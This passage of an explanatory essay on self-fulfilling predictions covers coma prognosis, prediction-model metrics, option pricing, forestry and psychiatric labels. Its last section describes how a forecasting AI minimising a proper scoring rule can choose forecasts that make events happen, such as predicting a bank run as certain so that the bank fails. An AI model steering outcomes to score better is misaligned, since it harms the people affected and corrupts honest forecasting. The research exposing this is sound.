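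A panel of three or four experts, drawn from a group of 38, reviewed each uncertain case. Each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. In 64 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more, and in 16 percent, every expert on the panel did.

The first figure is easy to misread, because it counts a case even if only one expert on the panel saw a 1 percent chance. With a threshold of 10 percent, at least one expert saw a chance that high in 14 percent of cases, and the whole panel did in only 18 of the 1,431. The typical estimate was below 1 percent. These estimates are also opinions. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to make such judgements without seeing what happens when treatment continues.

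Without expert opinion, the records establish only a range. The share of the whole group that could have recovered is 26 percent if every uncertain patient would have died anyway, and 86 percent if all of them would have lived. Elmer and colleagues consider this range too wide to be useful for prognosis.

#### Patients whose treatment continued

Better evidence comes from patients who stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, which ranged from full recovery to moderate disability. The other 68 were severely disabled or dead.

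The researchers checked four signs that guidelines treat as unfavourable. For each sign, the table gives the number of tested patients who had a good outcome and how many of them had shown the sign. The share who had shown it is the sign's false-positive rate.

| Unfavourable sign | Latest result within 7 days | Latest result within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
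| Severely abnormal brain waves | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
| No response in the brain's cortex to a pulse at the wrist | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| Very high blood level of a protein from damaged nerve cells | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

Combinations of signs predicted recovery better than single signs did. Among the 15 patients with at least two unfavourable signs in the first week, one recovered well. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two such signs, and none of them recovered well. But the group is small. Even if one in ten such patients could recover well, a group of 16 would contain no good recoveries about 19 percent of the time.

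Larger studies from South Korea and Italy, in settings where doctors did not withdraw life support, support the same conclusion. Goetze and colleagues report that no patient in either study had a good outcome after showing any recommended pair of unfavourable signs. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in such settings may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect the patient to die, even when law or custom prevents them from withdrawing the ventilator.

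The German study has a similar weakness, because the tests were part of normal care and the doctors knew the results. It also left out 39 patients whose life support ended early. Goetze and colleagues found that these patients' test results were similar to those of patients who did badly, or worse. The response in the cortex was missing in 48 percent of the 39, compared with 7 percent of patients with poor outcomes and none of those who recovered. This makes it less likely that doctors had given up on many patients who would have recovered, but doesn't rule it out, since nobody knows how those 39 would have fared.

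When the researchers used each patient's first test result instead of the latest one within 14 days, the false-positive rate rose from 3 to 18 percent for the reflexes and from 0 to 10 percent for brain waves. Doctors often withdraw life support between the third and tenth day, when these signs are less reliable than they will be a few days later. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours to do so.

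The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A prognosis based on several bad signs in the second week is probably very rarely wrong, but it identifies fewer than a quarter of the patients who will do badly. For the other patients, and for decisions in the first few days, the evidence that doctors are right is much weaker, and a long record of deaths after withdrawal does not strengthen it.

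### A better score alongside worse care

Hospitals that use prediction software commonly monitor its discrimination, meaning its ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly scores 1.

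van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the AUC can rise because a model is harming patients. Their example is hypothetical. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms, and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them and keeps treating those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients it helped.

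To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does not improve survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing, alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Because this model gives only two probabilities, one for each kind of tumour, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. These shares are 58 and 62.5 percent when everyone gets radiotherapy, and both are 70 percent under the new policy. The model therefore ranks patients better under the new policy, even though twenty more of them die.

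#### When does this happen?

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one, and afterwards it treats only patients above some predicted probability. The share of patients with each value of the feature stays the same.

If a hospital uses the model to direct treatment to the patients with the best outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. This can be good or bad for patients, depending on what the hospital did before. A hospital that used to treat no one widens the gap between the groups by helping the patients with the better outlook, while one that used to treat everyone widens it by withdrawing a treatment that helped the patients with the worse outlook.

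When the model instead directs a helpful treatment to the patients at highest risk, the AUC falls if the treatment works. Suppose 20 percent of high-risk patients and 5 percent of low-risk patients would have a heart attack, the groups are equally large, and a new drug halves the risk for the high-risk group. The drug prevents 100 heart attacks among every 1,000 high-risk patients, but the AUC drops from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that stopped using the model because of the lower AUC would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

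The paper works out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| The model directs treatment to | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worst outlook | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worst outlook | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

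The invented coma hospital belongs in the first row of the table, because its AUC would rise from 0.76 if every patient were treated to 0.86 if life support were withdrawn from some. But a hospital can use the table only if it has an AUC from a time when nobody acted on the predictions, and few hospitals have had a period when every coma patient stayed on life support.

A high AUC before deployment doesn't rule out harm either. The proof doesn't depend on how well the model did on historical data, so both good and bad models can lead to harm. In some simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. But these are calculations, and the paper reports no hospital where this has happened. The proofs also don't cover hospitals that already treat some patients and not others before they buy a model, as hospitals usually do.

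#### What if calibration stays the same?

Checking the radiotherapy model's calibration, meaning whether its probabilities match the actual rates, would have revealed the problem. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50 percent chance of surviving six months, which matched the old data, but under the new policy only 30 percent do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that medical researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

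The hospital might respond by retraining the model. The new version would give these patients a 30 percent chance, which matches the new data exactly, and the hospital would go on denying them radiotherapy. The retrained model would be stable in the sense of performative prediction, and neither its AUC nor its calibration would reveal a problem.

It might seem that the ideal model is one that stays calibrated throughout, without retraining. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting such a model is useless for deciding treatment. Take any group of patients. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its prediction equals the group's old survival rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the new survival rate, so the rate hasn't changed. The change in a group's survival rate is

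(new treatment − old treatment) × (effect of treatment)

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if it doesn't. For this to be zero, either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on it. The model may have caused no harm, but it has done no good either.

The conclusion is safest in a setting this simple. Real models use many features and give the same probability to quite different patients. If the model's use saved some of them and killed as many others, the group's death rate would stay the same and the model would still look calibrated. Outside causes could also hide a real change, for instance if a new drug introduced that year offset the harm.

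### Tests that can tell the difference

To tell whether a prediction helped cause the outcome it predicted, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Four kinds of study can provide this evidence, and their costs differ widely.

#### Randomised deployment

According to the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best experiment is a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics get access to the model, then compare how their patients fare. Comparing one hospital before and after deployment is cheaper, but other treatments and policies may also have changed.

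Such trials have to be large. In the invented coma hospital, 45 of 100 patients live if the doctors follow the model and 53 live if treatment continues for everyone. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 600 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if they randomise whole hospitals, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The Pittsburgh centre took more than twelve years to collect its 2,391 cases.

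A trial of this kind measures whether access to the model helps patients, which is usually what a hospital wants to know. It may not show whether the model's labels are right. Doctors without the model might withdraw life support from the same 40 patients based on their own tests. The 8 patients would then die in both groups, and survival would be equal.

Researchers can ethically run the trial while nobody knows whether the model does more good than harm. Once there is strong evidence either way, it would be wrong to give some patients the worse option. The trial can also be impossible because the effects spread from one group to the other. In the cat town, one breed registry serves every breeder, so researchers could not expose only half of them to the fur rule. They would have to randomise whole towns with separate registries and wait several generations.

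#### Withholding predictions

An institution can also run the model and hide its predictions from everyone who makes decisions. The cat clinics could do this easily. The program would store its prediction, the receptionist would open a record as usual, and the vet's note of the species would show every mistake. The only drawback is that the clinics must wait a while before using the program.

The method works only if the people making decisions don't have the same information from another source. Goetze and colleagues could not hide test results from the German doctors, who needed them for ordinary care. In the coma hospital, hiding the model's labels would achieve little if the doctors could read the same brain waves and reach the same conclusion.

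Some trials only partly separate the prognosis from decisions about treatment. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a protocol for a trial in cardiac-arrest patients, in which an outside doctor makes the prognosis without knowing which treatment the patient received. This doctor gives no advice on ending life support, and until the assessment has taken place, the patient's own doctors may not end it because they presume a poor outcome. These rules reduce the risk that hopes for one treatment will affect who stays on life support. They don't test whether the prognosis is right, because the patient's doctors may still act on it.

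Withholding a prediction is unethical when it warns of something treatable. For example, if a program has already proved good at finding collapsed lungs, a hospital can't hide the program's warnings for six months to see which patients get worse.

#### Following up rejected cases

Researchers can sometimes observe what happens to the people or animals that a model rejects. Monedo did this by lending to randomly chosen applicants without scoring them, at the cost of some unpaid loans. The random choice matters because the few rejected cases that an institution accepts for other reasons are seldom typical of the rest.

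Doctors can't randomly keep patients on life support against their wishes, and withdrawing it at random would be far worse. But they can follow patients who stay on it for other reasons. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients whose treatment continued despite poor test results and who left hospital in a coma or unresponsive. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. According to the paper, this suggests that its method of prognosis was probably not self-fulfilling. However, the patients who stayed on life support may have differed from those who didn't, for example in age or in what their families wanted.

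Finding no mistakes is also weak evidence unless the group is large. A common rule of thumb is that if none of *n* patients recovers, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 percent of such patients can recover, researchers would need to follow about 300 of them and see no recoveries.

Follow-up may have to continue for as long as the model is in use. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. People who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that cutoff. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't notice, because it no longer gives them ECMO.

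*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests searching existing records for patients whose doctors had no access to the model's prediction or continued treatment despite it. It also suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Both steps leave less data to learn from, and someone has to know which outcomes the predictions influenced.

#### Estimating the effect from data

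The easiest approach is to analyse data an institution has already recorded. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's features and the first model's prediction. If this works, a bank can use the second model to estimate how likely an applicant would be to default if the first model had made a different prediction.

Training a second model to learn how the first model's predictions affect outcomes often doesn't work, because people with the same features normally get the same prediction. In simulations based on American census data, the second model did worse than one that ignored the predictions once a different first model was in use. Adding a small random amount to each prediction solved the problem, though this was with data on 200,000 simulated people.

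Besides randomness and predictions that come in steps, they identify another condition that can reveal the effect: a deployed model more complicated than the world it describes. Suppose a person's risk of default would normally rise in a straight line with debt, but the bank's predictions follow a curve. If actual defaults also follow a curve, the predictions must have caused it. This method costs nothing and puts no one at risk, but the bank has to assume that the line would have been straight, which it can't check with the same data.

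The method also assumes that predictions change only outcomes, not people's features, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. Neither assumption holds for the cats, because the fur rule changes which kittens are born, and a breeder can switch to Persians after a neighbour's kitten is rejected.

For the coma hospital, adding randomness would mean deliberately altering the prognoses given to doctors, which would be indefensible. A cut-off is more promising. Suppose the model gives each patient a score, and doctors withdraw life support whenever the score is below 10. Patients with scores of 9.9 and 10.1 are almost equally ill, so without withdrawals they should survive at about the same rate. If 20 percent of those just above the cut-off live and none of those just below it do, then about one in five of the patients just below it would probably have lived if kept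 on life support. This comparison requires many patients close to the cut-off and doctors who apply it consistently. It also covers only borderline patients, so it can't show how many with a score of 2 would have lived.

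## Have theories and official categories made themselves true before?

Long before classification software existed, people acted on formulas, tables and official labels, and sometimes this made the world fit them better. The best-measured example is a formula for pricing options, a type of financial contract.

### What the option formula does

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset such as a share at a set price, called the strike price, on or up to a given date. A put option gives the right to sell. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula for pricing options in 1973. Robert C. Merton, whose father had written about the run on the Last National Bank, extended their work.

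The formula rests on the idea that a trader who sells an option can cancel the risk by holding the right number of shares. Suppose a share costs £100 and in a month will be worth either £110 or £90, and that loans carry no interest. A call option with a strike price of £100 will then pay either £10 or nothing. A trader sells the option and buys half a share. If the share rises, her half share is worth £55 and she owes £10, which leaves £45. If it falls, her half share is worth £45 and she owes nothing. Because she ends up with £45 either way, the combination must cost £45 today, however likely the share is to rise. Half a share costs £50, so the option must sell for £5. If it sold for £6, anyone could sell it, buy half a share and make £1 without risk. Such riskless trades, called arbitrage, would push the price back towards £5.

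In the full model the share price changes continuously, and the trader keeps adjusting the number of shares she holds. For a share that pays no dividend, the price of a call option is

*w* = *x* N(*d*<sub>1</sub>) − *c* e<sup>−*rT*</sup> N(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

where *d*<sub>1</sub> = [ln(*x*/*c*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*<sub>2</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub> − σ√*T*. Here *x* is the share price, *c* the strike price, *r* the interest rate on a riskless loan and *T* the time left in years. N(*d*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *d*. The last input, σ, is the share's volatility, or how much its price will fluctuate. Traders can look up everything except σ, which they have to estimate. For a three-month option with *x* and *c* both at £100 and no interest, the formula gives £3.99 if volatility is 20 percent and £5.98 if it is 30 percent.

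Traders can also use the formula in reverse, to work out the volatility implied by an option's price. If that option sells for £5.98, its implied volatility is 30 percent. The model gives each share a single volatility, so all options on one share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

### Did prices move towards the formula?

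*Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Yuval Millo, studies the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in April 1973. At first, the formula described prices there only roughly. The paper argues that prices then moved towards the formula, partly because traders used it. MacKenzie's chapter in *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) brings together the evidence on how well the formula fitted.

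| Period and market | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–69, New York | Prices in one broker's diaries and the formula | Rough fit, with sellers generally getting favourable prices |
| April 1973, Chicago | One trader's check on opening day | Call options perhaps 30–40% above the formula |
| August 1976 to August 1978, Chicago | Options on the same share with different strike prices | Typical deviation about 2% |
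| 1980s, before the crash | Options on share indexes | Deviation about 1% |
| After October 1987 | Options with different strike prices | No flat line |

The table makes the improvement look larger than it was. The opening-day figure is a trader's recollection, and it depends on the volatility he put into the formula. The 2 percent figure comes from the economist Mark Rubinstein, who avoided that problem by choosing the volatility that made the deviations as small as possible. His test could show whether option prices were consistent with one another, but not whether they were all too high. Still, other early tests found that Chicago prices differed from the formula's, and MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, notes that they initially differed more than New York prices had.

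Black sold sheets of prices calculated with the formula, which traders rolled up and carried on the trading floor. In 1975, a month's sheets for 100 shares cost $300. Traders commonly used them for "spreading". Suppose two options on the same share expire on the same day, but one has an implied volatility of 20 percent and the other 30 percent. A spreader buys the first and sells the second. Her buying pushes the first price up and her selling pushes the second down, which narrows the gap in implied volatility that Rubinstein measured.

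The formula also affected traders who doubted it. Gary Gastineau, who wrote a popular manual on options, thought its prices were too low. But anyone who trusted the formula was willing to sell at those prices, so the doubters had to match them or lose business. Even so, Gastineau recommended Black's sheets because he thought they were the best guide available to ordinary investors.

Not every formula could have done this. MacKenzie and colleagues point out that if a formula creates large opportunities for arbitrage, traders who exploit them will soon move prices away from it. The rumour about Merton's bank was not corrected in this way, because a depositor who knew the bank was sound could not profit by correcting everyone else.

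### Or did trading simply become cheaper?

The formula assumes that trading costs nothing, that traders can borrow the whole price of a share at the riskless rate, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. In 1973 none of this was close to true. Commissions were high, and an American rule called Regulation T banned traders from borrowing the whole price of a share.

Over the next decade the assumptions became more realistic. New York's fixed commissions ended on 1 May 1975. In 1982, exchanges introduced futures on share indexes, contracts that let traders in effect buy or sell a large block of shares cheaply and almost entirely on credit. If the formula describes prices in a cheap, competitive market, these changes alone could have brought prices closer to it. MacKenzie and colleagues accept that most of these changes had little to do with the formula, and they call the evidence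 for the effect of spreading circumstantial.

The two explanations overlap, because the formula helped make trading cheaper and easier. The exchange's lawyer recalled that regulators had worried that options were a form of gambling, and that the formula ended this worry. An exception to Regulation T also allowed professional options traders to buy shares entirely with borrowed money if they held close to the number of shares the formula recommended. The formula assumed that traders had unlimited credit, and they obtained this credit by using the formula.

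Records from the 1970s might show whether use of the formula or cheaper trading moved option prices. Black sold sheets for single shares as well as for sets of 100. If traders' use of the formula moved prices, the deviations from it should have shrunk soonest for options on the shares whose sheets many traders bought. If cheaper trading moved prices, the deviations should have shrunk at about the same time for all options that were traded equally often, whether or not traders had the sheets. This comparison would need Black's subscription records and have to allow for traders who photocopied one another's sheets.

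Evidence from other markets counts against the strongest claims on both sides. Moore and Juh, whose work MacKenzie and colleagues discuss, found that South African investors had an intuitive grasp of what determines option prices long before 1973, so prices partly fit the formula before it existed. They also found that options sold to ordinary investors in Johannesburg were about as badly priced in recent years as in the early twentieth century, even though the formula had been public for decades, so publishing a formula is not enough to make prices fit it. *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about Chicago, where the model shaped prices only under conditions that other forces had created.

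### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 percent, and futures on another index, the S&P 500, fell by 29 percent. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange nearly didn't open the next morning. The formula assumes that share prices follow a lognormal random walk, in which the logarithm of the price moves in small random steps that add up to a bell curve. Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that, on this assumption, the fall in the futures had a probability of about 10<sup>−160</sup>.

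Afterwards the line was no longer flat. Implied volatility varied with the strike price, a pattern called the volatility skew. Options that pay out in a crash became expensive compared with the others, and the skew was still there when MacKenzie and colleagues published their book twenty years later. They argue that the skew is too large to be only a correction for the bell curve's underestimate of extreme falls, and that it partly reflects traders protecting themselves against another collapse.

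MacKenzie uses the skew to answer the objection that the formula simply gave the right price and traders took a few years to learn it. If a mature market could settle only on the flat line, the line should have come back. The skew also shows that the two explanations of the earlier fit, cheap trading and use of the formula, are incomplete. Trading costs did not return to their 1973 level and traders kept using the formula, but prices no longer fit it. To keep prices on the line, traders probably also had to behave as if a crash of this size could not happen.

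Use of the theory may even have made the crash worse. In the 1980s many funds bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that used option theory to imitate a put option by selling shares or futures as prices fell. When many funds sold together, they could push prices down further and trigger more sales. The main official inquiry called this selling a major part of the crash, but MacKenzie and colleagues say nobody can prove or rule out that it made the crash worse. They call it "counterperformativity" when using a theory makes it less true. The traffic forecast had the same self-defeating effect, but here it was delayed by several years.

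The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options traded on American exchanges, later chose a risk model partly because using it might make crashes less likely. The Corporation sets the deposit each trader must pay as security. A model based on the bell curve raises its estimate of risk sharply after a crash, so the Corporation would have to demand much more money from traders who were already short of it. The model it chose treats extreme falls as fairly likely from the start, so a real one changes the estimate only modestly. Academic economists had largely abandoned this type of model by the early 1970s because it was hard to work with and matched some price data poorly.

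### Forests planted to match the tables

In finance, the better fit was a by-product of people trying to make money, but foresters in eighteenth-century Germany set out to produce a forest they could measure. They are the opening example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott.

Officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest contained and how much money it would bring in. In one method that Scott describes, assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put the matching nail into every trunk. They counted the nails they had left to work out how many trees of each size there were. Tables based on a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, then converted these numbers into volumes of wood.

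The tables did not fit old forests well, because these contained trees of many species and ages. Over the following decades, foresters cleared many of these forests and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of one age and often in straight rows. An official could now estimate the timber from the age and area of a stand without counting every tree. Scott calls this "legibility", meaning that a distant administrator can understand and manage a place from a few simple records. The new forests were less useful to villagers, who had relied on the old ones for grazing, firewood, food and medicine, none of which appeared in the timber tables.

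The first generation of planted spruce grew well, which seemed to prove the method right. Scott attributes this growth to the rich soil that the mixed forest had built up. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the trouble became clear only with the second planting, about a century after the first. Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. Stands of a single species and age were also vulnerable to storms and to insects that specialise in that species. Foresters later tried to replace what they had removed, for example with nest boxes for birds and imported ant colonies.

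Scott's history is mostly second-hand. For the early methods he relies heavily on Henry Lowood's essay *The Calculating Forester* (1990), and for the decline on Plochmann's summary, which is much weaker evidence than a series of yields from the same plots. There are also other possible explanations for the decline. Villagers raked up fallen leaves and needles as bedding for their animals, which took nutrients out of the soil, and the Bavarian scientist Ernst Ebermayer was already studying the damage in the 1870s. Foresters also planted a good deal of spruce on heath and overgrazed woodland, where the first generation had no rich old-forest soil to use up.

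German spruce also didn't keep declining everywhere. Using measurements from long-running experimental plots, Hans Pretzsch and colleagues found in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014) that stands of spruce and beech were adding wood 10 to 30 percent faster than comparable stands had in 1960, probably in part because of a warmer climate and longer growing seasons. Plochmann could still be right, because other conditions could have hidden a loss caused by repeated planting. To isolate that loss, foresters would have to compare first and third generations of spruce growing on similar soil in the same years. The vulnerability of single-species stands to storms and insects is much better established than any particular figure for lost growth.

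### A diagnosis that changed with its patients

People, unlike spruces, can learn how others classify them, and the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that this makes categories of people unstable. In what he called a "looping effect", people who receive a label may change to fit its description, but they also change in ways that nobody expected, and experts then have to revise the description.

Hacking's most detailed example, in *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to have several distinct identities and gaps in their memory. A few doctors had such patients in the 1840s, but those patients were quite different from the ones psychiatrists saw in the 1990s. Hacking thought doctors' expectations and patients' behaviour had shaped each other.

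Multiple personality was a very rare diagnosis until about 1970. Then a few sensational cases became widely known, and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. In his essay *Making Up People* (2006), Hacking says that early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to expect many personalities and tried to draw out more. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made multiple personality disorder an official diagnosis, which it renamed dissociative identity disorder in 1994. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* connects the 1980 decision with a wider move in psychiatry towards checklists of symptoms. Doctors learn from a published checklist what to look for, and patients can learn from it what their doctors expect.

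Many clinicians who treat the disorder would object that these patients had always existed, but psychiatrists used to diagnose them with something else, such as schizophrenia, and the numbers rose because doctors learned to recognise the condition. This resembles the claim that traders gradually learned the correct price of an option. Better recognition could explain the growing number of patients, but it less easily explains the jump from two or three personalities to 17, unless earlier doctors had stopped looking too soon. Better recognition and looping can occur together, and counts of diagnoses can't show how much each contributed. It would help to know whether untreated people who had never heard of the diagnosis had the same symptoms, but such people would be hard to identify.

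Philosophers have also objected to Hacking's claim that looping separates categories of people from those of natural science. He argued that a quark doesn't react to being called a quark. Muhammad Ali Khalidi replied in *Interactive Kinds* (2010) that other things also change because of how people classify them. Dogs have changed greatly because breeders chose which ones to mate according to ideas of what a dog should be. The decline of the Sphynxes in the cat story is another example. The objection weakens Hacking's claim that people are a special case, but it doesn't affect his account of the diagnosis. Awareness still matters in practice, because a patient, unlike a dog or a cat, can reject a label or campaign to change it.

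### Why the formula and the tables stopped fitting

The option-pricing formula and the forestry tables each fitted well for a time, then failed because of something their users could not control. Traders could bring option prices into line with one another and obtain easier credit, but they could not make share prices follow a lognormal random walk. Foresters could choose the species, age and spacing of their trees, but the tables included nothing about soil, fungi or beetles.

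The good results gave little warning because they mainly measured what people had already adjusted. Rubinstein's test compared option prices with one another, so prices could pass even if all of them ignored the risk of a crash. Foresters could judge the wood from a large first harvest of spruce, but they could learn very little from it about the soil.

Relying on one model had also made the parts of each system more alike. Funds with portfolio insurance all had to sell when prices fell, and spruces of the same age were all vulnerable to the same beetle. In a more varied market or forest, some buyers would have stepped in and some trees would have survived. So the uniformity that made each model fit better in ordinary years may have made the bad years worse.

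Some users could respond much faster than others. Traders could correct a small gap between two options within minutes, and after the crash they could set new prices as soon as trading resumed. A forester who learned that planting spruce was a mistake had to wait decades for a different forest to grow. The cat town is closer to the forest in this respect, because a breed also takes generations to recover.

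Multiple personality didn't break down in the same way, because psychiatrists changed its criteria, and eventually its name, as patients changed. A category that experts keep revising can go on fitting the people it describes, but that fit is poor evidence that the experts were right about them at the start.

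## Can AI systems that predict text or events make their own predictions true?

An AI system can help make its own predictions true in two ways. If it forecasts events, people can act on the forecasts and change the world to fit them, as the depositors did when they acted on the rumour about Merton's bank. If it is a language model, a program that learns to continue text, the system itself can change by learning from what people have written about AI systems and then behaving as they described. Hacking thought patients came to fit the published account of multiple personality in much the same way.

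### A machine that only answers questions

Some researchers have proposed building powerful AI as an "oracle", which makes forecasts but takes no actions of its own. Publishing a forecast can still affect events, even though an oracle sounds safer than a system that pursues goals.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story Abram Demski published in October 2019, is about this problem. It is the highest-rated post in *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a collection on the internet forum LessWrong. In the story, an engineer explains that an imaginary prediction machine's answer to a question isn't really separate from the observation it expects. Asking how likely an event is, given that the machine predicts it, therefore amounts to asking how likely the event is given that it happens. The answer is always 100 percent, so this check can't tell a good prediction from a bad one.

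John_Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, is a reply to Demski's story. In the discussion below it, Demski described how such a loop could start by accident. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he is going to do, and often does what it predicts. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular. The machine learns the new regularities, especially which predictions work best as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more regular still. The machine's accuracy improves partly because the man has become easier to predict, although making him so was neither his goal nor the machine's.

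### What a score for accuracy rewards

To train a forecasting program, developers need a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a score. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bank has a 30 percent chance of failing. The rule is proper if she can't expect a better score by announcing any number other than 30 percent, and strictly proper if she should expect a worse score from every other number. Squared loss is strictly proper. As in the coin example, its average is the event's unpredictability plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. If her forecast has no effect on the event, she can reduce only the gap, so she does best by announcing what she believes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, is also strictly proper.

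A forecaster whose forecast affects the event can also lower her loss by making the event easier to predict. Most work on scoring rules ignores this possibility. McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays her can influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes.

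Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. In their invented example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of *p*, the chance of a run is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

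The second part is zero when *p* is 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each of these forecasts is self-consistent, meaning the chance of a run after publication equals the forecast. The table gives the average squared loss for these three forecasts and two others.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
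| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100 percent has the lowest loss of any forecast, so a system that minimised its loss would predict that a run was certain, and the bank would probably fail. The system could instead give an honest forecast of 10 percent, which would leave the bank with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a run.

Squared loss gives the honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent the same expected score. Suppose the newspaper also gives the system a bonus of one point whenever a run happens. In ordinary forecasting, the rule would still be strictly proper, because the system's forecast couldn't affect whether it got the bonus. Here the forecast affects whether a run happens, so the bonus makes 90 percent score far better than 10 percent. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that grew into the paper, proves that for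 either outcome there is a strictly proper rule that rewards a forecaster for making that outcome more likely.

#### When only one forecast is self-consistent

The problem remains when there is only one self-consistent forecast. The red coin from the section on retraining had just one, at 76.7 percent, but a forecast of 90 percent had a lower loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, even where the world reacts only weakly to the forecast. They also prove that if the world's reaction is a smooth curve drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0 or 100 percent.

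The blog post explains this by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose tickets pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election, and a trader who thinks the candidate has a 60 percent chance buys every ticket on offer for up to 60 cents. She now wants the candidate to win. If buying another ticket at 61 cents would raise the candidate's chances, she may buy it at a small expected loss to make her other tickets more valuable, so the price she is willing to pay no longer shows how likely she thinks the candidate is to win.

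How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth depends on how strongly the world reacts to it. If each percentage point added to the forecast changes the event's chance by a quarter of a point, the paper's limit on the error under squared loss works out to 12.5 percentage points. The blog post gives a largest error of about 5 points for the logarithmic rule, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes and found that substantial errors were common, but they chose simple straight-line reactions, so the results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a real market.

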